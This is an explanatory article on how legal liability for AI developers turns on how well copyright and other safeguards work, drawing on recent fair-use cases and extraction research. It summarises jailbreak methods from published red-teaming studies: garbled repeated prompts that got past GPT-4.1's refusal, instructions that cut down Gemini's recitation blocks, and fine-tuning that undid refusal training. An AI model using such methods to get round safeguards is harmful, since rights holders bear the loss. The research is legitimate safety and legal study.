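# Legal rules that make AI liability depend on how well safeguards work

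## What does it mean for liability to depend on a safeguard?

Safeguards are technical measures that companies build into AI systems to prevent harmful or unlawful results. For example, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, or stop after quoting a few lines of a novel. In several areas of law, whether a developer (the company that trains a model or puts it on the market) is liable for a harm depends partly on how well its safeguards work. US copyright law, product liability law, the EU's AI Act and data protection law all have rules like this. No safeguard works every time, so the argument is usually about whether an imperfect one was good enough for the rule in question.

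An experiment from the late summer of 2025 shows why that is hard to settle. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to get whole books out of four commercial language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The team gave GPT-4.1 the opening words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and told it to continue the text word for word. It refused. A program then sent garbled versions of the same instruction, with digits in place of letters, capitals in odd places and words out of order, until attempt number 5,179 worked. After that, the team only had to keep asking for more text, which cost $1.37 in total. The model produced about 3,200 words of the first chapter nearly word for word, then output a statement that the chapter was over and refused to continue.

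The evidence on whether the safeguard worked is mixed. It blocked more than five thousand attempts and withheld 96 percent of a copyrighted novel, but outsiders using a simple published trick still extracted much of one chapter. Where it stopped them was partly chance. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later complied with the identical one, and the team got more text by starting again from the first sentence of each chapter.

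### How a book gets into a model and out again

A language model learns by predicting the next word. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a lawsuit book authors brought against the company, gives an example. The model receives text such as "drink red wine with" and assigns a probability to each possible next word, perhaps 35 percent to "chicken" and 20 percent to "beef". The training program compares this prediction with the actual next word and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. It repeats this millions of times on different excerpts. OpenAI argues that the weights end up holding general patterns of language and no stored excerpts.

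Cooper and Grimmelmann argue in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) that this misdescribes what happens. (Cooper, a computer scientist, is also an author of the Harry Potter study; Grimmelmann is a law professor.) They argue that a pattern can be as specific as "widely" coming before "regarded" in the first sentence of one Douglas Adams novel, and that a model that learns enough such patterns contains the novel. They have the stronger technical argument, because a model can't produce 3,200 words of a particular book by coincidence.

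Their essay separates three terms that people in these lawsuits often confuse. Memorization means that a model's weights retain training material that someone could reproduce exactly or nearly exactly. It happens during training, whether or not anyone ever sees the material. Regurgitation occurs when memorized material appears in an output, whatever the user intended. Extraction is regurgitation that a user causes on purpose, as Ahmed and colleagues did. An output can be recognizable without involving any of these. Cooper and Grimmelmann's example is an AI-generated picture of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, a scene that no training image contained. The picture is not evidence that the model memorized an image, but copyright law may still apply to it, because the law covers more than exact copying.

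Regurgitation also depends on chance, because chatbots normally pick each word partly at random. The same prompt can yield memorized text on the first try and something else on the second. A useful claim about regurgitation therefore has to specify the kind of prompt, the kind of output and the probability. Cooper and Grimmelmann add that a probability above zero can't be enough by itself, because a program typing random letters would also produce Dickens eventually. They expect it to matter in court whether common prompts yield memorized text 5 percent or 50 percent of the time, but they don't think any particular percentage settles a case.

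### The safeguards and their weak points

Developers can intervene before training, during it, and at several points afterwards.

The earliest option is to keep material out of the training data. OpenAI says it used a blocklist to filter out the websites of news publishers that are now suing it, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), a summary by a site that tracks copyright cases. Developers also remove duplicates, because a model trained on many copies of a passage learns it as a likely sequence of words and memorizes it more readily. Both methods miss some material. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has told a court that the texts most likely to reappear in a model's output are those that escaped deduplication.

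Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests but leaves much of the text it has memorized in place. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The raw version readily reproduced books, while the version with further training to follow instructions hardly did. Training that second version on Haruki Murakami's novels brought back most of the memorized text, including text by other authors. Business customers can often retrain a model, although someone typing into a chat window can't.

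Filters operate outside the model. An input filter screens the user's prompt before the model receives it. An output filter checks the response, for example by comparing it with a database of protected works, and blocks or changes it before the user sees it. A filter that uses a trained model to recognize copyrighted text will probably itself need training on that text. In the 2025 experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty reply with a link to a page about recitation of copyrighted material. The team reduced these interruptions partly by telling the model to continue without citation metadata.

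Monitoring comes later still, and much of it happens after the damage is done. A developer can search its logs for signs of misuse and close accounts. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* mentions provenance tags and watermarks, which help investigators work out where an output came from. Age checks control who may use a system or which version of it they get. A service may ask for a date of birth, demand an identity document, or estimate age from a face or from behavior. Stricter checks let fewer children through, but they also shut out some adults and collect more personal data about everybody.

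Because each safeguard has weaknesses, developers use several together. The *International AI Safety Report*'s 2025 update on technical safeguards and risk management calls this defense-in-depth: when one layer fails, another may still catch the problem. Even so, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past safeguards on many kinds of forbidden request, in every system it has tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also records that experts now take longer to find them for some models and some types of request. No system AISI has tested would therefore meet a standard of perfection, but a rule requiring reasonable effort could take account of the differences between companies.

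### Ordinary use and deliberate attack

In adversarial testing, also known as red teaming, people or programs use an attacker's methods to try to make safeguards fail, usually so that the weaknesses can be fixed. Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results on September 9, 2025, and waited 90 days before publishing. The procedure still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended.

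A safeguard can work well in everyday use and badly under attack, and litigants choose the figure that helps their case. In a second brief, filed the same day in lawsuits by The New York Times and other news publishers, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports 24 verbatim regurgitations in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI gives much less weight to deliberate attacks. Its expert tried adversarial prompts on 19 of the publishers' works, using techniques that OpenAI says "no ordinary user would conceive of". OpenAI calls the publishers' much larger forced tests "extreme attempts".

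Cooper and Grimmelmann reply to this kind of argument that an attacker can only extract what the model has memorized, and that the line between normal and abnormal prompting shifts. The book experiment supports the second point, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 continued the novel on a plain request, without a jailbreak. Cooper and Grimmelmann's best point is a comparison with computer security. A card processor that loses customers' financial data to a hacker can't excuse itself by saying that the hacker behaved adversarially, because resisting hackers is part of its job. They concede that whether AI developers should have a similar duty is a policy question about costs and harms. Someone who makes five thousand attempts to extract a chapter available in any library has done less damage than a thief with a million card numbers, and a sensible rule might treat the two differently.

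Evidence about ordinary use is also lopsided, because the developer holds the logs. In the news cases, a magistrate judge rejected OpenAI's proposal to search for the relevant conversations itself, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders to hand over all 20 million chat logs, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. The publishers say even that sample is compromised, and The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026) alleges that OpenAI made billions of conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them. OpenAI, in turn, asked the court in March 2026 for the prompts behind the examples of copying in the Times's complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). Without those prompts, nobody can tell whether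 the examples resemble ordinary use.

### Five roles for a safeguard in law

Which of these failures counts depends on the job the safeguard does in the legal rule. There are five such jobs.

1. A safeguard can be a factor in whether an act is permitted. A court that weighs fair use, the US defense for some unlicensed copying, may consider whether a model trained on novels gives the novels back to its users.
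2. It can be the measure of reasonable care or of a defective design. Parents who sue over a chatbot that encouraged their child to self-harm may argue that an affordable filter would have ended the conversation.
3. It can be a duty owed to a regulator. The EU AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission can fine a provider that doesn't, even if nobody has been hurt.
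4. It can be a condition of a defense or a safe harbor, meaning a rule that shields anyone who meets stated conditions. US law protects websites from damages over their users' uploads only if, among other things, they have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers and carry it out.
5. It can be evidence of knowledge or intent. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) the US Supreme Court treated a file-sharing company's failure to develop filters as one sign, alongside others, that it meant its users to infringe.

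The Harry Potter chapter would matter differently in each role. On fair use, OpenAI could argue that nobody will go to that much trouble instead of buying the book. In a case about reasonable care, the other side could answer that five thousand garbled copies of one instruction should be easy to spot, and would ask how much it would have cost to block them. A regulator might care less about the chapter than about whether the company had tested for this kind of failure and acted on the results. Under a safe harbor, the size of the leak might not matter if the company had met the conditions. If the issue is what OpenAI knew, the important fact could be the date of the researchers' message, because OpenAI had notice of the weakness from September 9, 2025.

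These roles can also conflict. A thorough internal test is good evidence that the company took care, but if the test report describes a failure that the company then doesn't fix, it is also good evidence that the company knew about the failure.

### Rules under which a good safeguard is no excuse

Some liability is strict, meaning it doesn't depend on fault. In most US states, a manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a product that left the factory with a flaw, however careful its inspections were. Direct copyright infringement is similar. As Cooper and Grimmelmann explain, whoever makes an infringing copy is liable regardless of intent or knowledge. State of mind does matter for contributory infringement, which is liability for an infringement that someone else, such as a user, commits, so liability can depend on who made the copy.

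It matters even more if the model itself counts as a copy. In a case that the music-rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, a German court found that both the memorized text in the model and the outputs extracted from it can infringe. The ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote about it in January 2026. On that view, an output filter comes too late, because the infringing copy is in the weights even if no user ever sees it. Only measures that prevent or remove memorization would help.

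Even under strict liability, a US developer that has made a copy can plead fair use, and its safeguards matter to that defense. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a company which defends memorization as purely internal copying must ensure that the copying stays internal. Safeguards can also affect damages. US law allows up to $30,000 for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, and a developer that made a serious effort to prevent copying can more easily deny willfulness.

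### Three terms of procedure

The side with the burden of proof must convince the court, and it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. A developer that pleads fair use carries this burden, while a plaintiff who alleges a defective design normally has to prove the defect. A motion to dismiss asks the court early in a case to throw out a claim because the plaintiff would have no case even if every alleged fact were true. Summary judgment is a decision without a trial, which a court may grant when the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about any fact that matters.

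A judge who denies a motion to dismiss decides only that the plaintiff may try to prove that a safeguard failed. The judge can also drop some claims and keep others. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the court dismissed claims in the Times and Ziff Davis cases on August 6, 2026, and both cases went on. Summary judgment goes further, because the judge looks at the evidence. OpenAI asked for summary judgment on September 4, 2026, and the news publishers have their own motion on the training claims. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on November 2 that the parties were still waiting for a ruling. At that point, the count of 24 regurgitations in 20 million conversations was one side's evidence, and no court had accepted it.

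## When does US fair use depend on a model not reproducing its training data?

OpenAI's pending motions rely on fair use, as does most of the US dispute over AI training. A developer that pleads fair use accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that it copied the works, but asks the court to allow the copying. Training usually involves copying whole books, articles or songs, so the parties soon turn to arguing about what the developer did with the copies and whether users can extract the text from the model.

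No US court has made a working safeguard a formal requirement of fair use. But judges have relied heavily on the absence of regurgitated training text, and two large cases with such text in the record are still undecided.

### Where output controls enter the four factors

Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors that a court must consider:

1. what the copier uses the work for, and whether that use is commercial;
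2. what kind of work it is;
3. how much of the work the copier took, and how important that part is;
4. how the use affects the work's market or value.

Under the first factor, courts mainly ask whether the use is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. The second factor protects creative works more than factual ones and rarely decides a case. Judges weigh all four factors together, so a developer can lose on one or two and still win.

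The third fair use factor is the amount of the work used. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, has applied it by asking how much text the copier makes available to the public as a possible substitute for the original. A literal reading would seem to weigh against anyone who copies entire works. Under the court's reading, an output filter matters a great deal, even though it doesn't reduce the amount copied in training.

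The fourth factor concerns market harm. A reader who can get a novel out of a chatbot has less reason to buy it, so a filter that stops the chatbot from reproducing the novel prevents one kind of harm. It can't prevent others that copyright owners allege, such as competition from machine-written novels or the loss of fees for licensing works as training data.

### The book-scanning cases

The Second Circuit developed its approach in two cases about scanned library books. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), university libraries had pooled millions of scans in a shared digital library. Anyone could search it, but the results showed only page numbers and the number of hits on each page. Readers with print disabilities could get full copies. The court found both uses fair, according to a summary by the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend. The authors also argued that hackers might steal the scans.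 After reviewing the libraries' evidence of their security measures, which the authors had done little to rebut, the court rejected this argument. It left room for a new claim if the facts changed.

In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Google Books case, a search showed users up to three snippets from a book, each about an eighth of a page. Repeating the search brought up the same snippets. Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in every ten. It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, where a few lines might be all the reader wanted.

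In something close to adversarial testing, the plaintiffs' lawyers then had researchers run searches for weeks to piece together as much of each book as they could. The researchers never reached 16 percent of a book, and most of what they collected was scattered. The court saw no significant harm to the market in this, but added that a coherent block of that size "would raise a very different question". Google also kept the full scans on computers that the public internet couldn't reach, which answered the argument about hackers.

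Google won even though its limits were imperfect. But those limits were fixed, so a blocked page stayed blocked whatever anyone typed. Refusal training doesn't guarantee that, so a developer that relies on Google Books has to offer test results instead.

The same court rejected a fair use defense in *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018). TVEyes recorded television around the clock and let subscribers search the transcripts, much as Google let readers search books, but it then played them clips of up to ten minutes. The court accepted that the service was somewhat transformative, but ruled against it because subscribers could watch practically everything they wanted from Fox's programs.

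### The Copyright Office's report

In May 2025 the US Copyright Office applied this reasoning to AI in the third part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. The Office wrote that copying whole works ordinarily counts against a developer, but that the third factor may weigh less heavily where effective limits stop the model from outputting protected material. On this view, adequate safeguards help a developer but don't decide the case. Under the fourth factor, the Office recognized lost sales, diluted markets and lost licensing fees as possible harms. Safeguards against reproducing training data mainly address lost sales. The Office did not specify a failure rate above which a safeguard is no longer adequate.

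The Copyright Office's report is not binding. Courts decide what the Copyright Act means, and they follow the Office only as far as its reasoning persuades them. The law firm Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025) notes that the report is also a "prepublication" version. Goodwin found the Office's views on pirated training data similar to those of Judge William Alsup, who ruled on Anthropic's training a month later. Alsup disagreed with the Office on two other points, holding that the Copyright Act gives authors no right to a market in training licenses and doesn't protect them against competition from AI-assisted writing.

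### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors, including Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic over books it used to develop Claude. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in the *Order on Fair Use* (June 23, 2025) that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but that keeping the pirated copies in a permanent library was not.

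Alsup assumed in the authors' favor that the models had memorized their books almost word for word and could have reproduced them on request. The evidence included a remark that the models memorized "A LOT, like A LOT". Memorization did little to weaken Anthropic's fair use defense, because users had no direct access to the models. Software screened both prompts and responses, and the authors didn't allege that Claude had ever given anyone an infringing copy. Alsup compared the software with Google's limits on book snippets.

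On the first factor, he found the training "spectacularly" transformative, regardless of what the models had memorized. If training reasonably required copies inside the model, those copies were part of the same transformative use. (The German court in the GEMA case, by contrast, treated memorized text in a model as an infringing copy.) On the third factor, he quoted the Google Books test and called the copying "especially reasonable" because none of the authors' text had reached the public. On the fourth, he found that the training copies had not displaced sales of the books in any way that counts under the Copyright Act. He wrote that "this would be a different case" if infringing text had reached users.

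Alsup's order contains no measurement of how well the software worked. He took his description of it from the authors' own expert, and since the authors alleged no infringing output, neither side had much reason to test it. When he wrote that the software ensured that no infringing output ever reached users, he was describing an undisputed record, so a developer would be unwise to cite the sentence as a finding that such filters are reliable.

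Anthropic's lack of another kind of safeguard, internal controls on access and use, counted against it. Hundreds of engineers could make further copies from its pirated library. Alsup observed that the universities and Google, by contrast, had gone to great lengths to secure their scans through technical measures and contracts.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, also of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled for Meta in a similar case. Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Chhabria's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) is more useful on safeguards than Alsup's order, because in this case both sides had tested them.

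Meta had trained its models further to stop them from reproducing certain text, including copyrighted material, and called this training "mitigations". Its expert used prompts designed to draw out memorized text and never got more than 50 tokens (words and punctuation marks) of the plaintiffs' books from any model. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens from the Llama model most prone to repeating memorized text in 60 percent of her tests, but she conceded that Llama couldn't reproduce any significant percentage of the books. Judge Chhabria concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books.

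He doubted that the third factor mattered much in this situation. With so little text coming out, copying less of each book would hardly have reduced the risk of substitutes. The test results counted under the fourth factor, which he regarded as the most important. Authors can try to show market harm from AI training in at least three ways, he wrote:

- They can show that the model regurgitates their works or produces close imitations. This failed on the evidence. Chhabria pointed out that the Second Circuit had tolerated snippets adding up to as much as 16 percent of a book.
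- They can claim lost fees for licensing the works as training data. This failed as a matter of law, because otherwise any copyright owner could defeat fair use by pointing to the fee for the very use in dispute.
- They can argue that the model will flood the market with competing works. Chhabria expected this argument, known as market dilution, to win many future cases. These authors had barely raised it and had no evidence for it.

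Market dilution limits what any safeguard against copying can achieve. If readers buy machine-written romance novels in place of human ones, the human novelist loses the sale even if the two books share no sentences. Meta argued that only infringing outputs should count, and Chhabria replied that this "can't be right". He also rejected Alsup's comparison with teaching schoolchildren to write well, because a single person with a language model can produce countless competing works. He did mention one control that would bear on dilution, configuring a model so that it can't write anything as long as a book. A developer that did this would give up something customers want.

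The 50-token result has limits too. It covers the books of thirteen authors, and Chhabria's account of the experts' tests mentions only prompting. Anyone can also download Llama's weights and retrain the model, which is how Liu and colleagues brought memorized text back. Another plaintiff could reasonably ask whether a mitigation deserves much weight if a user can remove it by retraining, and Chhabria himself wrote that Llama "cannot currently" be used to read the books.

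### Did the two judges make safeguards a condition?

Some lawyers think fair use depends on a model not reproducing its training data. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *From Books to Bots* (2025) advises developers to install robust output filters because the absence of infringing outputs "was central to the court's fair use finding" in Bartz v. Anthropic. Ballard Spahr (2025), another firm, reads the decision more narrowly. The plaintiffs alleged no infringing outputs, so in its view the court never addressed whether outputs could create liability. The U.S. Copyright Office's short case summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, mentions both the missing allegation and Anthropic's filtering software but does not indicate which one the ruling depended on.

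The narrower reading of Bartz, that Alsup did not make fair use conditional on a filter, is better. He did describe the filtering software and then write that "as a result" the authors alleged no infringing copies, and he returned to the point under three of the four factors. But a judge who meant to set a condition would normally say what satisfies it, and he said nothing about how good a filter has to be. He found training transformative regardless of memorization, and "especially reasonable" suggests that he would have thought the copying reasonable anyway. He said that authors could sue if infringing outputs appeared, but left open whether such a suit would undo fair use for the training or only reach the outputs. If it undid fair use, a developer could owe damages for every work it trained on, rather than only for the works that appeared in outputs.

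The narrower reading fits Kadrey less well. Those plaintiffs argued that Llama regurgitated their books, and they had an expert's tests to support the claim. That argument failed because the amounts were tiny. Chhabria wrote that if Llama could generate significant portions of the books, this "would threaten the market" for them, so the outcome on that theory depended on what the model output. Even there, any such condition concerns the result. A developer could meet it without a filter by keeping its model from memorizing anything, and would fail it if an expensive filter still let whole chapters through.

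Neither decision binds other judges. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims in Bartz, so no appeals court reviewed Alsup's reasoning on training.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that the first appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use decided against the developer, in a case where the system output no protected text. The developer, Ross Intelligence, was a start-up that built a search engine for lawyers. A user typed a question in plain language, and the system returned relevant passages from about ten million court opinions, which are free for anyone to copy.

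To train Ross Intelligence's legal search engine, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". Many of the questions came from headnotes, the short statements of an opinion's points of law that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. The trial court found it beyond reasonable dispute that 2,243 headnotes had been copied.

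In his *Memorandum Opinion*, trial judge Bibas (2025) reversed much of his own 2023 ruling and rejected Ross's fair use defense. He found that the third factor favored Ross because no headnote ever reached a user, but that the first and fourth factors outweighed it because Ross had set out to compete with Westlaw. Ross also relied on its outputs on appeal. Its question for the appeals court, reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, described a search engine "that produced only non-infringing outputs".

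The Third Circuit affirmed on September 29, 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and held that Ross had used Westlaw's headnotes for a highly similar purpose, to become a direct competitor. Ross had advertised its product against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. Ross's system never displayed a headnote to users, and an output filter could not have improved on that. The decision means that keeping protected text away from users isn't enough when a developer copies a rival's work to build a substitute for it.

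It is less clear how far this extends. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's system was "not a generative AI", because it only returned existing passages. Alsup had relied on that difference to distinguish the trial court's ruling when he considered Claude. A general chatbot doesn't substitute for a novel the way one legal search engine substitutes for another, but a chatbot that trains on newspapers and then answers questions about the news is closer to being a substitute for them.

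Critics also dispute whether headnotes deserve copyright protection. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) faults the court's treatment of merger, the doctrine that copyright doesn't cover wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Ross would have won with the same outputs if the court had decided merger differently.

### Song lyrics and the guardrails agreement

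*Concord v. Anthropic* is closer to the "different case" that Alsup described, because the plaintiffs complain about outputs. The music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO allege that Anthropic trained Claude on their lyrics and that Claude gave the lyrics to users. Judge Eumi Lee is hearing the case in California.

Early on, the publishers asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would restrain Anthropic until the court decided the case. The parties settled the part of that request about outputs, and in January 2025 Lee approved their agreement. It requires Anthropic to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and apply similar ones to new models. Anthropic may change the guardrails but not materially weaken them. If the publishers report that the guardrails are failing to block lyrics, Anthropic must investigate and explain in writing what it will do, or state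 that it won't act. Anthropic admitted no liability, and Lee made no finding that the guardrails were adequate. Still, the agreement gives the publishers a way to complain about a failing safeguard without first proving infringement.

In March 2025, Lee denied the rest of the publishers' request, which was to stop Anthropic from using their lyrics to train future models. She found the request too open-ended because it covered a large and changing catalogue of songs, and she wasn't persuaded that the publishers would suffer harm that money couldn't repair. She didn't decide whether the training was fair use.

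That issue is now before Judge Lee on summary judgment. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) describes the publishers' March 2026 motion, which covers 499 songs. They ask her to rule that both the training and the outputs infringed and that neither was fair use.

Anthropic responded in April with its own motion, summarized in PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Anthropic relies on Bartz and Kadrey to argue that the training was transformative, and says the lyrics were collected along with other text from the web. It says it has long had guardrails against reproducing lyrics and later strengthened them. It also argues that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs in evidence. The night before Anthropic filed,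 the publishers dropped their contributory infringement claims, the kind governed by the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony*.

The point about the publishers' agents is weaker on fair use than it looks, because an output that a copyright owner requested may not infringe but can still show what the model makes available. In Google Books, the Second Circuit considered the authors' own search campaign, and Chhabria accepted tests by the plaintiffs' expert. The improved guardrails help Anthropic with its current models, but they also give the publishers a reason to ask what got through before the improvements.

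In August the publishers replied that if Anthropic has no particular need for their lyrics, it had no good reason to copy them, and that Claude's lyric outputs show why it did so anyway, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). Alsup rejected a similar argument about books. He reasoned that a developer needs an enormous amount of text, so using any one work is about as reasonable as using another. But he added that no text had reached the public, and Anthropic can't rely on that part of his reasoning if the publishers prove that Claude output their lyrics.

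Lyrics are also short, so fifty tokens that would be a trivial part of a novel may be the whole chorus of a song. Chhabria acknowledged that a small excerpt can matter if it is the heart of a work, and Google showed no snippets from short poems for much the same reason. A safeguard that is good enough for books could therefore be inadequate for songs, even if it lets through the same number of words.

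At the first of her October 2026 hearings, which lasted all day, Lee seemed open to Anthropic's defense and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics written by Claude might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later one, she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. The categories matter because a full lyric supplied on request competes with a licensed lyrics site, while a new song with a few borrowed phrases may not compete with any existing product.

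Music publishers have sued Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a separate case over more than 20,000 songs. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed the claims but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint. That dismissal doesn't decide the motions over the 499 songs.

### The OpenAI cases

In the larger litigation before Judge Stein in New York, the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo. OpenAI argues, much as Meta did, that training on articles is transformative and that verbatim copies reach users too rarely to replace the originals. The company carries the burden of proof here and relies on its expert's count of verbatim outputs.

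PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) describes the publishers' opposition to OpenAI and its partner Microsoft over both training and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). With RAG, the system fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. The model can then repeat an article it hasn't memorized, so removing duplicates from the training data doesn't prevent this. A limit on how much of the fetched article the answer may contain does protect the publisher, which makes RAG more like Google's snippets than training is. A good summary may also keep a user from visiting the newspaper's site, even if it copies no sentence.

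The Justice Department has sided with OpenAI on training, telling Stein that training generative tools on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad infringement liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The department has an interest in the case but isn't a party to it, and Stein is free to reject its view.

Stein must follow the Second Circuit's decisions in Google Books and TVEyes, while Bartz, Kadrey and Ross are only persuasive authority. He will therefore have to decide whether ChatGPT is more like a search engine that shows three lines of text or one that plays ten minutes of video. OpenAI's low count of verbatim outputs would help it on that issue, but would help much less if Stein accepted the market dilution theory. Chhabria thought that a model able to report accurately on current events might greatly harm the print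 news market, and he did not assume it would have to copy any articles to do so. Rijo reports that several outside briefs in the OpenAI case attack the dilution theory. As of early December 2026, no ruling by Stein or Lee on the summary judgment motions had come to light.

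## How well do copyright safeguards hold up when measured?

In the OpenAI cases, OpenAI's expert found only 24 verbatim reproductions of news articles in 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Academic researchers, working with other models and other methods, have extracted almost entire novels from commercial systems. These findings can both be true, partly because the teams counted different things. One study, for example, counted any five matching words in a row.

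### What researchers have extracted

Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The usual test of memorization gives a model the first half of a 100-token passage and checks whether it produces the second half exactly. Researchers who have the weights can also calculate the probability of the exact continuation without having to generate it. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, Cooper's team applied this kind of probabilistic test to 50 books and 17 models and found that some models had memorized entire books nearly word for word. Given a short piece of the original text, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could generate the rest of some books.

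These models had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests, and no company filter checked their output. The study therefore shows how much text a safeguard may have to block, but it can't show how well any safeguard does so.

Ahmed and colleagues ran their Harry Potter experiment on commercial systems, which do have safeguards. The team recovered 4 percent of the book from GPT-4.1. Its best runs on the other models recovered 95.8 percent from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 percent from Grok 3. Claude refused at first and complied after 258 attempts.

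The percentages measure near-verbatim recall, the share of a book that reappears in long, unbroken stretches of almost identical text. Short matches don't count, so coincidence can't explain the scores. But Harry Potter was an extreme case. The team tested eleven books still in copyright, mostly ones that Llama had heavily memorized, according to Cooper's team. Most experiments recovered 10 percent of the book or less, though Claude produced nearly all of two of the eleven. The team used the settings that extracted the most text from each model, and it makes no claim about which company's system is riskier overall.

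Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors, after retraining the models as a customer could. The retraining taught each model to expand plot summaries into prose, a plausible job for a writing assistant. The team then gave each model summaries of books it had not been retrained on. The models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some books, including single passages of more than 460 words. Unmodified GPT-4o reproduced about 7 percent on average, and none of its matching passages exceeded 26 words.

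That comparison is between the best cases and an average. Models retrained on Haruki Murakami's novels averaged 49 percent on other authors' books, still a very large increase.

The 49 percent average comes mostly from short matches. Liu and colleagues count a word as covered if it falls within a run of at least five matching words in any of 100 responses to the same summary. They removed phrases that the summary already contained and checked that unrelated books score much lower. About 77 percent of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and under 6 percent were in runs of 50 or more. Nobody could read a novel this way, because they would need the original to know which fragments of the 100 responses were right.

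The retrained GPT-4o, however, reproduced 69 percent of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words. A copyright owner would do better to cite that figure than the 85 to 90 percent.

The team also has good evidence that retraining uncovered text the models already contained. Retraining on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels extracted about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as retraining on Murakami did. Retraining on machine-written stories produced almost no long passages. A customer with an ordinary commercial purpose could therefore accidentally undo much of a safeguard's effect.

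### What OpenAI's expert found in real conversations

OpenAI gave the count of 24 in its September brief in the news cases, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), and repeated it in an October 23 filing that PayAuthors summarizes. The rate is 1.2 per million conversations, or about 1,200 per billion if the sample is representative. With only 24 cases, the true rate could be between roughly 0.8 and 1.8 per million due to chance alone.

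Even a low rate can produce many reproductions. The New York Times says that OpenAI has compressed tens of billions of consumer conversations for storage. At a rate of 1.2 per million, every ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 reproductions.

The plaintiffs' experts did not find higher rates, at least as OpenAI reports their work. In the book authors' case, OpenAI (2026) gives similar figures. Converted to a common unit, the counts are:

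| Whose expert | Works | Reproductions per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | News articles | 1.2 |
| The Times and Daily News group | News articles | 1.1 |
| Ziff Davis | News articles | 0.2 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | News articles | 0.08 |
| The Intercept | News articles | 0.02 |
| OpenAI | Books | 0.7 |
| Book authors | Books | 0.3 |

Each publisher's expert seems to have looked only for that publisher's own works, which would help explain the low rates for the smaller publishers. The copied passages were also short. According to OpenAI, the longest in the news cases were 29 and 43 words. OpenAI's expert found 14 passages in the book case, of which 12 had 32 words or fewer and the longest had 122.

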